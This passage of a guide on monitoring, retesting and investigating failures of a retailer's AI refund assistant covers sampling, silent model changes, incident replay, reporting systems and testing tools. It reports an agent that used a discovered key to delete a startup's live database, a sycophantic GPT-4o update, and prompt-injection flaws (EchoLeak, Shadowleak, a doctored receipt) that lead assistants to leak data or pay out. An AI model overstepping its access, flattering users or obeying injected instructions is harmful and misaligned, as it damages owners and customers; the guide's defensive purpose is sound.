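Say the assistant normally fails in 0.5% of conversations, or 100 a month, and something doubles that to 1%. A random sample of 400 would contain four failures on average instead of two. The retailer has to choose how many failures should trigger an investigation:

| Failures that trigger the alarm | False alarms in normal months | Chance of catching the doubling in any one month |
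|---|---|---|
| 3 | 32% | 76% |
| 4 | 14% | 57% |
| 5 | 5% | 37% |
| 6 | 2% | 21% |

An alarm set at five failures keeps false alarms down, but it usually misses the doubling. It has a 25% chance of missing the doubling three months in a row, during which about 300 extra customers get a bad answer. If the retailer read 2,000 conversations a month and set the alarm at 16 failures, it would catch the doubling about 84% of the time, with about the same share of false alarms. At three minutes a conversation, the reading would take 100 hours a month instead of 20.

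It is cheaper to look where failures are more common. Suppose automated flags, complaints and requests for a person pick out 1,000 conversations a month, and 60 of these are failures. The other 19,000 contain the remaining 40. The retailer still reads 400, but takes half from each group:

| | Share of conversations | Normal failure rate | Failures expected in 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 5% | 6% | 12 |
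| Not flagged | 95% | 0.21% | 0.4 |

If failures double in both groups, there will be about 1,060 flagged conversations, and 120 of them (11%) will be failures. An alarm set at 19 failures among the 200 flagged conversations would catch the doubling about 82% of the time and go off falsely in about 3% of normal months.

Targeted sampling distorts the overall failure rate, though. In a normal month the two halves together have about 12.4 failures in 400 conversations, which looks like a rate of 3.1%, six times the true one. The retailer can correct this with the same weighting it used for its test results:

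0.05 × 6% + 0.95 × 0.21% = 0.5%

The weighted estimate is right on average but imprecise in any one month. In about two months out of three, the 200 unflagged conversations will contain no failures, and the estimate will drop to about 0.3%. A single failure among them raises it to nearly 0.8%. The figures also stop being comparable if somebody rewrites the flags, because the failure rate among flagged conversations can then change even if the assistant hasn't.

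The retailer shouldn't drop the unflagged half to save time. If all 100 extra failures were of a kind no flag catches, the alarm would be no more likely to go off than in a normal month. Reviewers would have to notice the new kind of failure from the one or two examples they came across in the unflagged half.

None of this applies to the hard gates, where a single confirmed case starts the incident response.

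### What practitioners told NIST

The report by Rao and colleagues, which NIST released in March 2026 as AI 800-4, is the broadest survey so far of what people find difficult about monitoring. In April and May 2025, the agency held three workshops: one with 33 federal staff, one with 26 outside experts, and a larger one with 157 people, including deployers, researchers and testers. The researchers also reviewed 87 papers. They sorted the material into six categories of monitoring, to which the retailer can match its own measures:

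| Category | NIST's question, in short | Example for the refund assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does it still work as intended? | Share of answers that misstate the policy |
| Operational | Is the service consistent? | Failed order lookups |
| Human factors | Is it clear and useful to people? | Customers who ask about the same order again |
| Security | Can people attack or misuse it? | Receipts with hidden instructions |
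| Compliance | Does it follow the rules? | Whether customers are told that they are talking to an AI |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it benefit people more widely? | Whether one group of customers loses more valid claims |

Participants complained that they had no standards to monitor against and that it was often unclear what to measure. They wanted baselines, and thresholds for taking action, but some organisations had no plan for what to do when they found an anomaly. They also cited the cost of monitoring, the shortage of qualified staff, and the difficulty of keeping human review going as use grows.

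Another gap was the lack of correct answers to compare live results with. These often arrive late, cost a lot or never arrive. A reviewer might accept the retailer's answer about returning a coat, for example, and the warehouse might reject the coat three weeks later. The retailer should therefore recheck some reviewed conversations once the orders are settled.

Human factors came up proportionally more often in the workshops than in the papers, which gave more space to security. This could mean that researchers have neglected human factors, as Rao and colleagues suggest, though it may also reflect who attended the workshops.

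The report is useful for spotting a missing category, but it collects opinions and doesn't compare methods. For example, it doesn't specify how often to monitor, so a deployer still has to calculate its own sample sizes.

### Changes nobody at the retailer approved

Some changes come from outside the team that runs the assistant. The legal department may edit a policy page, or a Christmas promotion may bring in thousands of first-time customers. Someone might post on a forum that the assistant pays at once if you write that the item arrived broken, and the share of such claims would then rise without any hidden text or clever attack. The retailer could notice this by comparing the claims with what the warehouse finds in the returned boxes.

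Employees can also make changes without the usual approval. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) mentions three incidents in 2025 in which Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, ran on altered instructions because of rogue employees or bad updates.

The supplier can replace the model without changing its name. According to DeepSeek's *Change Log*, the company did this with deepseek-v4-flash on July 31, 2026, with deepseek-v4-pro on August 13 and with deepseek-flash on October 17. Developers didn't have to change their software, so nothing forced them to retest. DeepSeek reported better benchmark scores each time. In October it also reported shorter outputs, and a shorter answer about refunds might leave out the option of a replacement.

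A deployer may also not notice when a provider retires a model. When DeepSeek retired V4 Flash in September, it temporarily sent requests for that model to V4.1 Flash, so applications that requested the old model kept working but used a different one. DeepSeek (2026) also announced, with four days' notice, that requests for the larger V4 Pro would go to V4.1 Flash from September 14, then reversed the decision because users wanted to keep V4 Pro.

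Staying on a fixed model version helps, but the model's behaviour can still change. The 2025 faults at Anthropic were in the software and hardware that run its models and didn't involve a new version. From August 5, Anthropic sent about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs, which made the answers worse. A routine load-balancing change made the problem more common, and in the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16% of requests. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so some users were affected much more than the average suggests.

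Two other bugs overlapped with this one, and one occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. If a fault affected 0.8% of the retailer's conversations, a random sample of 400 would include about three affected conversations, and some of those would still have acceptable answers.

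Such small changes seem to be fairly common. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) checked 189 model services from ten providers every hour for more than four months, tracking the probabilities that each model gave to possible next words (or parts of words). These probabilities shift when the model or its set-up changes. The study found 37 suspected changes on 29 of the services, and 34 of the changes involved open-weight models, whose files anyone can download. The method detects very small changes, so these results don't show how many would have mattered to a customer. One provider, Nebius AI, replied that it makes changes regularly but couldn't give details.

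### A daily check on the model

The retailer can catch larger changes by running a fixed set of, say, 50 policy questions every day against a frozen copy of its documents. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) also uses a fixed set of prompts to detect when a model service changes its behaviour. Repeating the same 50 questions gives a poor estimate of the failure rate in real use, but it works well for noticing changes because the difficulty of the questions stays the same from day to day.

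The daily check also helps find the cause of a problem. If the live failure rate rises but the daily results stay the same, the likely causes are new documents, customers or attacks. If both get worse, the model or the instructions are the first things to investigate. The check can miss a fault that affects only a small share of requests, as the misrouting at Anthropic did in its first weeks.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* describes a more sensitive method. It searches for prompts where two next words are almost equally likely, because a tiny change in the model can then alter which word it usually picks. In the paper's tests, the method was about as accurate as those that need more access to the model, and it cost a thirtieth as much as the next best method that uses only the output. But it relies on low temperature settings, which Haiku 5.5 doesn't allow. A retailer also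 has little use for alerts about changes too small to affect refunds.

*Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) points out that much of the research on checking model services tests whether a provider has swapped one model for another. A deployer that has fixed its model version needs to know whether the model offered under the same name still behaves as it did last month, and a test designed to tell two models apart may average out that change.

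### Which changes trigger which tests

IMDA describes three occasions for retesting in its Starter Kit:

| Occasion | Tests to run |
|---|---|
| Scheduled review | A small, targeted part of the original tests, or more if much has changed |
| User feedback on something the tests didn't cover | Updated tests that include it |
| Significant change to the model, instructions, features, architecture or connected systems | The same tests again |

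The review schedule depends on how quickly the subject changes. IMDA recommends more frequent reviews where safety depends on current information, as with clinical guidance, and notes that the tests can also go out of date.

This is a sensible starting point, but the retailer needs more detail about partial runs. It could adapt the table like this:

| Change | What the retailer runs |
|---|---|
| New model, or a new version under the old name | Everything, including attacks |
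| New instructions, even a single line | Everything |
| New tool or a higher refund limit | Everything, plus attacks on the new route |
| Edited policy page | Document search, questions on that topic and the hard gates |
| New group of customers | New cases written with those customers in mind, and the hard gates |
| New attack or new kind of complaint | Cases based on it, and the hard gates |
| Worse results in the daily check | The daily check again, then everything if the results are still worse |
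| No known change | A different sample of about 100 cases each month, and the hard gates |

Even a one-line change to a model's instructions can justify rerunning every test, as Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* shows. In April 2026, Anthropic instructed its coding assistant to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had found no decline. After users complained about quality, Anthropic ran a broader set of evaluations, and one showed a 3% drop. It removed the line four days after releasing it.

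The same investigation found a bug that made the assistant forget its earlier reasoning, and a lower default effort level that users disliked. These two problems and the new instruction affected different users at different times, which made the decline look random. The retailer should therefore avoid releasing several changes in the same week. It should also specify the effort level in its software, because somebody else can change the default.

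When new instructions cause failures, IMDA suggests also testing the model and instructions alone, without document search or earlier messages. If the failures continue, the retailer can stop looking for the cause in its policy documents.

The full suite for the refund assistant would contain the 773 policy cases, valid claims that the assistant should accept, the attacks on each route, runs that check every tool call, and a case for each past failure. Someone has to maintain the suite, because a policy change makes some of the expected answers wrong. A test customer whose kettle arrived on June 12 is within the 30-day limit in June but not in August, so the test copy also needs its own clock. The retailer should keep some cases hidden from the developers.

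### Running the old and new versions side by side

When the new version has passed the suite, the retailer can try it on real messages without letting it answer anyone, which engineers call a shadow run. The old version continues to serve customers while the new one receives copies of their messages. The new version can look up the same orders, but its payment tool moves no money.

A program can check whether the two versions take the same action (paying, refusing, asking for more information or passing the customer to an employee) in response to the first messages of, say, 2,000 conversations. If they differ in 60, staff can read those 60 pairs of replies without knowing which version wrote which, and judge the result with the paired comparison used for test cases. They should also read some pairs in which the actions match, since both versions may be wrong, or one may take the right action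 but give the wrong deadline.

A shadow run is less useful after the first reply. If the new version asks for a photograph and the old one doesn't, the customer never sends one, so nobody finds out how the new version would have continued. To test whole conversations, the retailer has to send a random 5% of customers to the new version, with the same stopping rules as in the original trial. Anthropic's remedies in 2026 included gradual releases and "soak periods", in which a change stays at one stage for a while so that problems have time to appear.

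Customers' ratings shouldn't decide whether a changed model passes. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that flattered users and endorsed their doubts and anger. The update did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour seemed slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific pre-release test for flattery and released the update anyway. It finished the release on April 25, 2025 and began withdrawing the update three days later. A refund assistant that agreed with every customer would probably also get excellent ratings until customers learned that they wouldn't receive the refunds it had promised.

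OpenAI took about 24 hours to return fully to the previous version, although it reduced the effects sooner by changing the model's instructions. The retailer should practise switching back before it needs to, and have staff ready to take over the chats during the switch. Afterwards, it should check the model identifier in the logs and run the daily questions, because a supplier that has retired the old model may still accept requests for it but answer them with the new one.

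## Investigating and reporting incidents and vulnerabilities

The customer who complained on November 20 had reported her broken kettle 20 days after delivery, within the 30 days the policy allows. The assistant applied a 14-day deadline and refused the refund, so the retailer owes her $40 and has to find out how many other customers it owes.

### Containing the failure and saving the evidence

The retailer first sends every conversation about damaged goods to staff, while the assistant keeps answering other questions. Switching the assistant off would be safer, but it would send more than 600 customers a day to the phone queue. If the assistant had leaked an address, which is a hard gate, the retailer would have to switch it off anyway.

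Before anyone edits the policy pages or anything else, the retailer should copy the documents, search index, instructions and settings, and suspend the automatic deletion of logs.

EU law will bar providers of high-risk AI systems from altering a system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of an incident's causes until they have told the authorities. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) lists software updates, configuration changes and modified log files as possible alterations. A refund assistant isn't high-risk, but the retailer still can't find the cause of an incident in a system it has already changed. Sending conversations to staff avoids this problem because it leaves the assistant unchanged.

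### Replaying the conversation

To reproduce the failure, the retailer restores the inputs and setup from the logs, sets the test clock to November 20, and replays the conversation in its test copy.

The first two replays give the correct deadline, but the retailer shouldn't close the case yet, because the model's answers vary from run to run. In 40 replays, the assistant wrongly refuses the claim 12 times. A failure that occurs in 30% of replays has a 49% chance of not showing up in the first two.

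According to the logs, the search had returned two pages about damaged goods, the current one and last year's, which had a 14-day deadline. The old page is the obvious suspect. To check, the retailer changes one part at a time, keeps everything else the same, and runs 40 replays of each version (the results are invented):

| Change | Wrong refusals in 40 replays |
|---|---|
| None | 12 |
| Old policy page removed | 0 |
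| Last month's instructions restored | 11 |
| Fallback model used | 9 |
| Delivery date typed in by hand, without the lookup tool | 13 |

Removing the old page is the only change that makes a clear difference. If the page had no effect, a result as lopsided as 12 to 0 would occur about one time in 10,000. Chance could easily produce the differences between the other rows and the first.

With five replays of each version, the retailer could easily have blamed the wrong part. A change that does nothing has a 17% chance of passing all five, so there was a 42% chance that at least one of the retailer's three ineffective changes would appear to work. Nine clean replays in a row are decent evidence of a fix when the failure occurs 30% of the time, but rarer failures need more replays, such as 149 for one that occurs 2% of the time.

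The retailer can also add the old page to a conversation that went well. If the wrong deadline then appears, the retailer has much better evidence that the page caused the error than it would get from removing the page alone.

A change that stops a failure doesn't always identify the faulty part, though. Suppose the retailer leaves the old page in place and tells the assistant to follow the most recent page, and the wrong refusals fall to one in 40. The original instructions may not have contained a mistake, but they gave the assistant no way to choose between two pages. It makes sense to remove the old page and keep the new instruction.

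If the failure had never come back in the unchanged version, the retailer would have to suspect a cause the replay can't recreate, such as a fault on the supplier's servers that day. Only the supplier could confirm such a fault.

The retailer still needs to find out how the old page got there. An employee restored it on November 2 while preparing the Christmas promotion. Nobody ran the tests for an edited policy page, because nobody thought of restoring a page as editing it. The daily check didn't catch the problem either, since it uses a frozen copy of the documents.

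### Counting and repaying the customers

The retailer can now search its logs for everyone the old page may have affected:

| Conversations from November 2 to 20 | Number |
|---|---|
| All | 12,000 |
| Search returned the old page | 900 |
| Reply mentioned 14 days or two weeks, in English or Spanish | 260 |
| Of those 260: refused a valid claim | 85 |
| Of those 260: gave the wrong deadline, but the customer had not claimed | 120 |
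| Of those 260: did no harm | 55 |

Reading the 260 replies takes staff about 13 hours. The text search misses refusals that don't mention a deadline, so staff also read a random 100 of the other 640 conversations and find two more refusals. That suggests about 13 among the 640, but the true number could be as high as 45.

Reading all 640 would take another 32 hours. Writing to all 900 customers takes less work and also reaches people who gave up after hearing the wrong deadline. Some will reply with claims the retailer doesn't owe, which seems tolerable.

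The letter should state the mistake and the correct deadline, and name a person to contact. The retailer should pay the refused claims it has identified, without making customers reapply. If a customer's 30 days ran out after the assistant gave the wrong deadline, the retailer should still accept the claim.

Before the assistant handles damaged goods again, the retailer removes the page and makes the search ignore any page past its expiry date. It then reruns the replays, the document-search tests, the questions about damaged goods and the hard gates. It also writes new test cases with other products and other outdated pages, because the same employee may have restored more than one. It adds these cases to the test set permanently.

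### Three documented failures

#### A wrong statement to a customer

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) is a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, asked Air Canada's chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers could apply for the reduced fare up to 90 days after the airline issued the ticket, even if they had already travelled, but it linked to a page with the opposite rule.

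Moffatt applied within a week and spent months asking for the money. In February 2023 an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the issue so it could update the chatbot. But Air Canada didn't pay, and later argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot said and that Moffatt could have found the right answer elsewhere on the website. The tribunal rejected both arguments and awarded Moffatt C$812.02, including interest and fees.

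Air Canada never explained how the chatbot worked, so it may not have used a language model, but it needed the same test either way. Staff could have taken each rule on the bereavement page, asked the chatbot about it as a customer would ("I've already flown, can I still apply?"), and compared the answers with the page. The chatbot's answer contradicted a page it linked to, so a tester wouldn't have needed technical knowledge to notice the error.

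#### A hidden-instruction flaw

EchoLeak was a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a company's emails and files. An outside attacker could send an employee an email containing hidden instructions. When the employee later asked Copilot an ordinary question, Copilot could send confidential information to the attacker without the employee clicking on anything.

*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reports that the security company Aim Security found the flaw in January 2025 and told Microsoft privately. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, and both companies made it public on June 11. Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had exploited it, so EchoLeak was a vulnerability but not, as far as anyone knows, an incident.

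A company using Copilot probably couldn't have discovered the whole attack, which got past several of Microsoft's defences in turn. But it could have tested whether outside text influenced answers that also drew on confidential files. Staff could email a harmless instruction to a test account, ask Copilot about something else, and see whether the instruction changed the answer. If it did, the company could restrict which files Copilot could read until Microsoft fixed the problem. Reddy and Gujral similarly recommend keeping external content separate from internal documents and giving the assistant as little access as possible.

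Deployers may find no trace of such an attack in their own logs. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes Shadowleak, a related 2025 flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research tool. It points out that the stolen data would have left from OpenAI's servers, so the customer's own monitoring might have recorded nothing. Investigators would have needed OpenAI's records.

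#### A harmful action by an agent

In April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus, deleted the database of a startup called PocketOS. Smith (2026), in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, writes that the agent found an access key in the company's code during a routine task and used it to delete the live database and its backups. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*, also reports that the deletion took nine seconds. The details are less certain than in the other two cases because these sources are a blog post and a news story, not a technical investigation.

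PocketOS could have put a dummy key in a copy of its code, given the agent a similar task, and checked whether it used the key. If it hadn't, that would have been only mildly reassuring, because the agent might use the key in only one run in a hundred. A conventional check of every key the agent could find, to see whether any could delete live data or backups, would have been more useful.

Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* describes a similar case, in which an agent with access to a production server reportedly wiped a finished season.

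### Whom to tell

The retailer has to tell the affected customers about the old policy page, but its supplier can do little with that information. The retailer should tell the supplier about failures that involve the model, its filters or its servers. For example, if a doctored receipt gets the assistant to pay, the same trick may work on thousands of other applications.

Other deployers that use the same faulty component need to know about the fault. If the retailer had bought its assistant from a software company, and the product's search kept returning withdrawn pages, the company should warn its other customers.

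Under EU data protection law, a company must normally also report a leak of personal data to a regulator within 72 hours, unless the leak is unlikely to put anyone at risk. So if the assistant gives out customers' addresses, the retailer may have to report the leak before it finishes investigating.

Finally, the retailer can remove customers' details and submit the case to a public database. The AI Incident Database accepts reports from the public, and its incident numbers had passed 1,690 by September 2026.

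### Forms for reporting flaws and incidents

Even specialists often don't know where to send a report. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 reporting systems run by AI developers, security agencies and incident databases, and consulted 49 experts. Only three of the systems let people report anonymously. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields, but most asked for little about the model beyond its name. To fix a flaw, developers also need to know the model's version and whether the person used the model through a website, a programming interface or another company's product.

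Someone who finds a flaw in several models usually has to report it to each developer separately. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same flaw.

Their solution, FLARE-AI, is a single form that can send one report to many recipients. In line with work that Longpre and others published in 2025, it accepts any flaw, whether or not it has caused harm or involves an attacker. The form starts with three yes-or-no questions:

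1. Has the flaw already caused harm?
2. Could someone with bad intentions use it?
3. Does it involve child sexual abuse material?

The first two answers determine which later questions appear. Six fields are required, and a full report has up to 30. If the third answer is yes, the person gets directions to the proper authorities and can't submit the material, because even possessing it as evidence may be illegal. Otherwise, they can download the report or send it to any of dozens of developers, agencies and databases.

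The form supports coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the organisations that can fix a flaw, gives them time to do so, and then publishes. EchoLeak became public this way. Longpre and colleagues had security researchers try early versions of the form on real flaws the researchers had found, and changed the parts that confused them. There is no evidence yet that FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster repairs.

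The OECD's form is meant for policymakers who want to see patterns across countries. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, took 88 criteria from four existing frameworks and reduced them to 29. Seven are compulsory. The retailer's report on the old policy page could look like this:

| Compulsory field | Retailer's entry |
|---|---|
| Title | Refund assistant applied an outdated deadline |
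| Description | Wrongly refused at least 87 claims for damaged goods over 18 days |
| How the AI system is related | Contributing factor, along with human error |
| Submitter | Employee of the deployer |
| Supporting material | Both policy pages and three anonymised replies |
| Severity | Incident |
| Type of harm | Economic |

This is quick to fill in, but the name and version of the system, the number of people affected and the steps to reproduce the failure are all optional. Another retailer could learn from the report that outdated pages cause failures, but without those details it might not learn whether its own product has the same fault.

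Definitions of "incident" also vary. The OECD uses "incident" for events that caused harm and "hazard" for those that plausibly could. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) uses "incident" for both. Combined counts from different reporting systems could therefore mix actual harms with potential ones.

### Why software vulnerability records fit badly

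Security teams record ordinary software flaws in the CVE system, which gives each publicly known vulnerability a number. A record typically names the affected versions, and a separate score called CVSS rates the severity from 0 to 10. These records and scores work well when a flaw is either present or absent in a particular version and an update removes it.

The doctored receipt found by the retailer's testers worked in nine of ten attempts, but that rate applies only to the retailer's own set-up. The rate might be 20% with different instructions, so a version number isn't enough to tell who is affected. Because the attack sometimes fails anyway, one failed attempt doesn't prove that a repair worked.

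Severity also depends on the application. The same receipt could cost this retailer $100 at a time, but it would be harmless in an assistant that can't make payments. In the version of CVSS used for EchoLeak, the difficulty of an attack is either low or high, so attacks that work 90% and 20% of the time can get the same score.

EchoLeak did get a CVE number, but according to *Compositional Threat Analysis*, Microsoft scored its severity at 9.3 (critical), while the US National Vulnerability Database scored it at 7.5 (high). A deployer therefore shouldn't decide how urgent a flaw is from the score alone. Scorers also disagree about ordinary software, so this difference doesn't prove that the scoring system fails for AI.

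Many AI failures don't belong in the CVE system. The failure with the old policy page, for example, involved no attacker, and no software update would have fixed it.

A more useful record of an AI flaw would include the full set-up, the date, and how many attempts triggered the flaw before and after the repair. For example, it would include "12 of 40 attempts before, 0 of 40 after" instead of just "fixed".

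### Duties under the EU AI Act

The Act requires reports only of serious incidents, meaning those in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of obligations meant to protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Under Article 73, the provider of a high-risk system must report such an incident to the authority in the country where it happened. The Act uses "provider" to mean the organisation that develops a system and puts it on the market, such as a maker of recruitment software.

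| Serious incident | Latest date for the provider's report |
|---|---|
| Widespread infringement, or disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days after becoming aware |
| Death | 10 days after becoming aware |
| Any other | 15 days after becoming aware |

These deadlines are maximums, and the provider can send an incomplete report first. Article 26(5) also requires deployers to immediately tell the provider about a serious incident, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. If a deployer can't reach the provider, it takes on the provider's reporting duty.

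The duty to report can still apply when a human decision comes between the AI system's output and the harm. In the Commission's draft, an AI system can cause harm indirectly, for example when it wrongly marks someone as unreliable and a lender then refuses them a loan. But the draft covers only significant, large-scale infringements of rights, so that authorities don't receive too many reports of minor infringements.

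These duties have hardly begun in practice. Article 73 has applied since August 2, 2026, according to the amended text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. However, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus, postponed both the deployers' duty and the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. Article 73 therefore seems to cover little until December 2027. Most systems already in use when the postponed rules take effect will be exempt unless their design changes significantly.

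Suppliers of the most powerful general-purpose models already have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. OpenAI had filed such a report by September 2026, though Hennis (2026) doubts in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* that the EU AI Act required it. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that in November the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

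The Act does not require the retailer to report its wrong refusals. From December 2027, however, a company that uses AI to rank job applicants will have to report it if the software excludes people because of their ethnicity. The company should therefore know in advance how to reach the provider and who will contact them.

### Why firms stay silent

A company that reports a failure creates evidence against itself. Air Canada's admission about "misleading words" ended up in the tribunal's decision. It probably made little difference, because Moffatt had a screenshot, but a cautious lawyer would still have advised the employee not to write it. The Commission has tried to reduce this fear by saying that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. That may reassure a supplier dealing with the AI Office,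 but it doesn't stop a customer from suing. A law that kept incident reports out of court would go further, but it would deny injured people evidence they may need.

Reputation is another reason, because the first retailer to publish its errors looks worse than competitors that don't count theirs. Compulsory reporting removes that disadvantage, and *AI Incidents* (Dixon and Frase, 2025) proposes combining it with voluntary reports and reports from the public. But compulsory reporting takes up everyone's staff time, and companies that fear a fine may report trivial cases, which the authorities have to read.

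Some companies can't easily share what they know because their logs contain customers' personal details and their contracts may forbid them to discuss a supplier's product. Anonymous or confidential reports help, but other deployers may not be able to tell whether they use the same product, and nobody can ask an anonymous reporter for missing details.

Keeping a flaw secret can also protect people for a while. Publishing EchoLeak in January 2025 would have shown attackers how to steal data from companies that had no fix. But waiting until June meant that, for about five months, deployers of similar assistants didn't know to check for the same weakness. A shared reporting system also creates a risk, because a collection of unrepaired flaws would be valuable to attackers. FLARE-AI reduces this risk by not storing reports centrally, but the organisations that receive them still have to keep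 them safe.

The retailer has little reason to hide the old policy page. It has already told its customers and paid the refused claims it found, so a public report adds almost no liability. The retailer should send the doctored receipt to the supplier at once and publish the details only after the supplier has had time to respond.

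## Tools, benchmarks and testers that public bodies provide

A retailer with developers, a refunds team and a warehouse can do most of its own testing, but a firm with five employees may not know how to design a test, have software to run one, or know which outside testers are good. Public bodies now offer some help with each of these, much of it free. Singapore seems to offer the most to companies that build on other people's models.

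### Written methods

IMDA's Starter Kit is probably the best starting point for a firm that doesn't know where to begin. The five risks and many of the pass-mark rules that the retailer used come from it. IMDA published version 1.0 in January 2026, after more than 60 companies commented on it. The kit takes a deployer through choosing risks and pass marks, testing the whole application and then its parts, and analysing the failures. It is voluntary and sets no universal pass mark, so a firm that follows it can't claim to have "passed" it.

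Reading the kit may not be enough without outside help. CREX, the startup that estimates hotels' carbon emissions, had trouble knowing where to start. It learned to rank its risks in an incubator programme run by Meta, with guidance from IMDA and the consultancy Deloitte.

The January kit doesn't cover agents, so IMDA announced a second kit for them on October 14, 2026. It covers the tools an agent uses, the information it opens, the decisions it makes along the way, and whether it respects its permissions, according to *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents for safety* (Chee, 2026). A tester who followed it should catch an assistant that opens six other customers' orders before refunding the correct one.

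The agent kit has four steps: identify risks, design tests, analyse results and logs, and keep monitoring and retesting (AsiaOne, *'No single safeguard is sufficient'*, 2026). IMDA consulted more than 20 deployers and testers, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The kit is less than two months old, so it is too early to know whether companies that use it find more failures.

In January 2026, the US standards agency NIST issued draft guidance for more technical readers. The document, AI 800-2, covers automated benchmark tests of language models and accompanies NIST's statistical guidance, AI 800-3. It advises evaluators to decide what they want to measure before choosing a benchmark, record how they ran it, and claim only what the results support. A small retailer will probably find it more useful for reading a supplier's benchmark results than for testing refunds.

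In August 2026 NIST also published a draft framework called TEVV-Athlon (TEVV stands for testing, evaluation, verification and validation). Deployers can borrow ideas from the draft, but they shouldn't write it into contracts, because NIST may change it.

### Moonshot and Inspect

Project Moonshot is a free, open-source program for running tests. IMDA launched it in 2024, and IMDA's non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, develops it. Someone has to install it with a few commands, listed in AI Verify Foundation's *aiverify-moonshot*, but the tester can then work in a web browser.

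AI Verify Foundation's *Run Starter Kit for LLM-based App Testing* describes how to run tests in Moonshot. The tester selects the application or model, enters an access key, picks a collection of tests and chooses how many prompts to run. Some tests need a second key for the model that grades the answers. Moonshot then produces a rating from A to E and a file with every prompt, answer and verdict.

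The retailer has to connect Moonshot to the test copy of its assistant, which takes a programmer some time. Moonshot comes with ready-made connections to suppliers such as Anthropic and OpenAI, but these make it easy to test the model alone by mistake. The Anthropic connection would test Claude Haiku 5.5 without the retailer's refund instructions, policy documents, filters or tools.

Many of the ready-made tests also suit a general chatbot better than a refund assistant. AI Verify Foundation's *Starter Kit Cookbooks* lists these among the tests available in Moonshot:

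| Collection | Test | Prompts | Use for the refund assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | MMLU, exam questions on 57 subjects | 17,487 | Almost none |
| Hallucination | Facts About Singapore | 276 | None |
| Undesirable content | AILuminate, on crime, hate, self-harm and similar subjects | 900 | A quick check of the filters |
| Data disclosure | AILuminate, on privacy | 100 | A quick check |
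| Adversarial prompts | CyberSecEval prompt injections | 251 | Ideas for attacks |

IMDA advises deployers to check that an application with a narrow subject declines questions outside it. A refund assistant that did this would decline questions about US history, so it would score very poorly on MMLU even though it was working as intended.

The data disclosure test is the one most likely to mislead the retailer, because its 100 prompts can't refer to the retailer's customers or orders. The retailer could mistake an A on this test for passing its own hard gate on leaking a customer's address. IMDA acknowledges that generic benchmarks won't cover the particular data an application can reach, so the retailer still needs its invented customer with an address that appears nowhere else.

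Deployers should also check how letter grades are assigned. In an example toxicity test in the AI Verify Foundation's *moonshot-data*, scores run from 0 to 100, lower scores are better, and anything from 0 to 19 gets an A. If the score is the percentage of toxic answers, as it seems to be, an application could give toxic answers to 19% of the test prompts and still get an A. Deployers can set their own scale, and should use a stricter one for a public chatbot.

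Some of the graders are old. Moonshot's instructions specify GPT-4o, a model from 2024, for judging privacy and prompt-injection tests, and a small model called Llama Guard 2 for judging most of the undesirable content. These models may be good enough for such simple questions, but the retailer should compare their grades with its staff's on a sample of answers, as it would with any grader.

Moonshot is more useful for the retailer's own cases. A custom test set is a file that pairs each input with a target answer, so the refunds team could write policy questions in a spreadsheet and a developer could convert them. The basic format has no place for an order record or an expected tool call, so it isn't enough to test whether the assistant paid $40 once or twice.

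Inspect, from the UK AI Security Institute, is better suited to that. The institute released it as open-source software in 2024, and researchers use it widely. A test in Inspect has three parts: a set of cases, a "solver" that runs each case through the system being tested, and a "scorer" that grades the result. The solver can be an agent that takes many steps with tools. Inspect logs each step and can run the tools in an isolated environment. For the refund assistant, the solver would hold a conversation with the test copy, and the scorer would check the dummy payment log.

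The drawback is that somebody has to write all this in Python. A firm with no programmer could run Moonshot's ready-made tests after some help with installation, but it probably couldn't do much with Inspect. With either program, a firm still has to decide what a good refund answer looks like.

### Test sets for local law, language and culture

Most public benchmarks reflect American or European ideas about what is offensive or illegal. Singapore has done more than most countries to produce alternatives. For Litmus, its testing service for government chatbots, Goh and colleagues included prompts in Singlish, a colloquial English that mixes in Malay, Tamil and Chinese dialects. They based the prompts about hateful content on traits protected by Singapore's Workplace Fairness Act, such as age, nationality and marital status.

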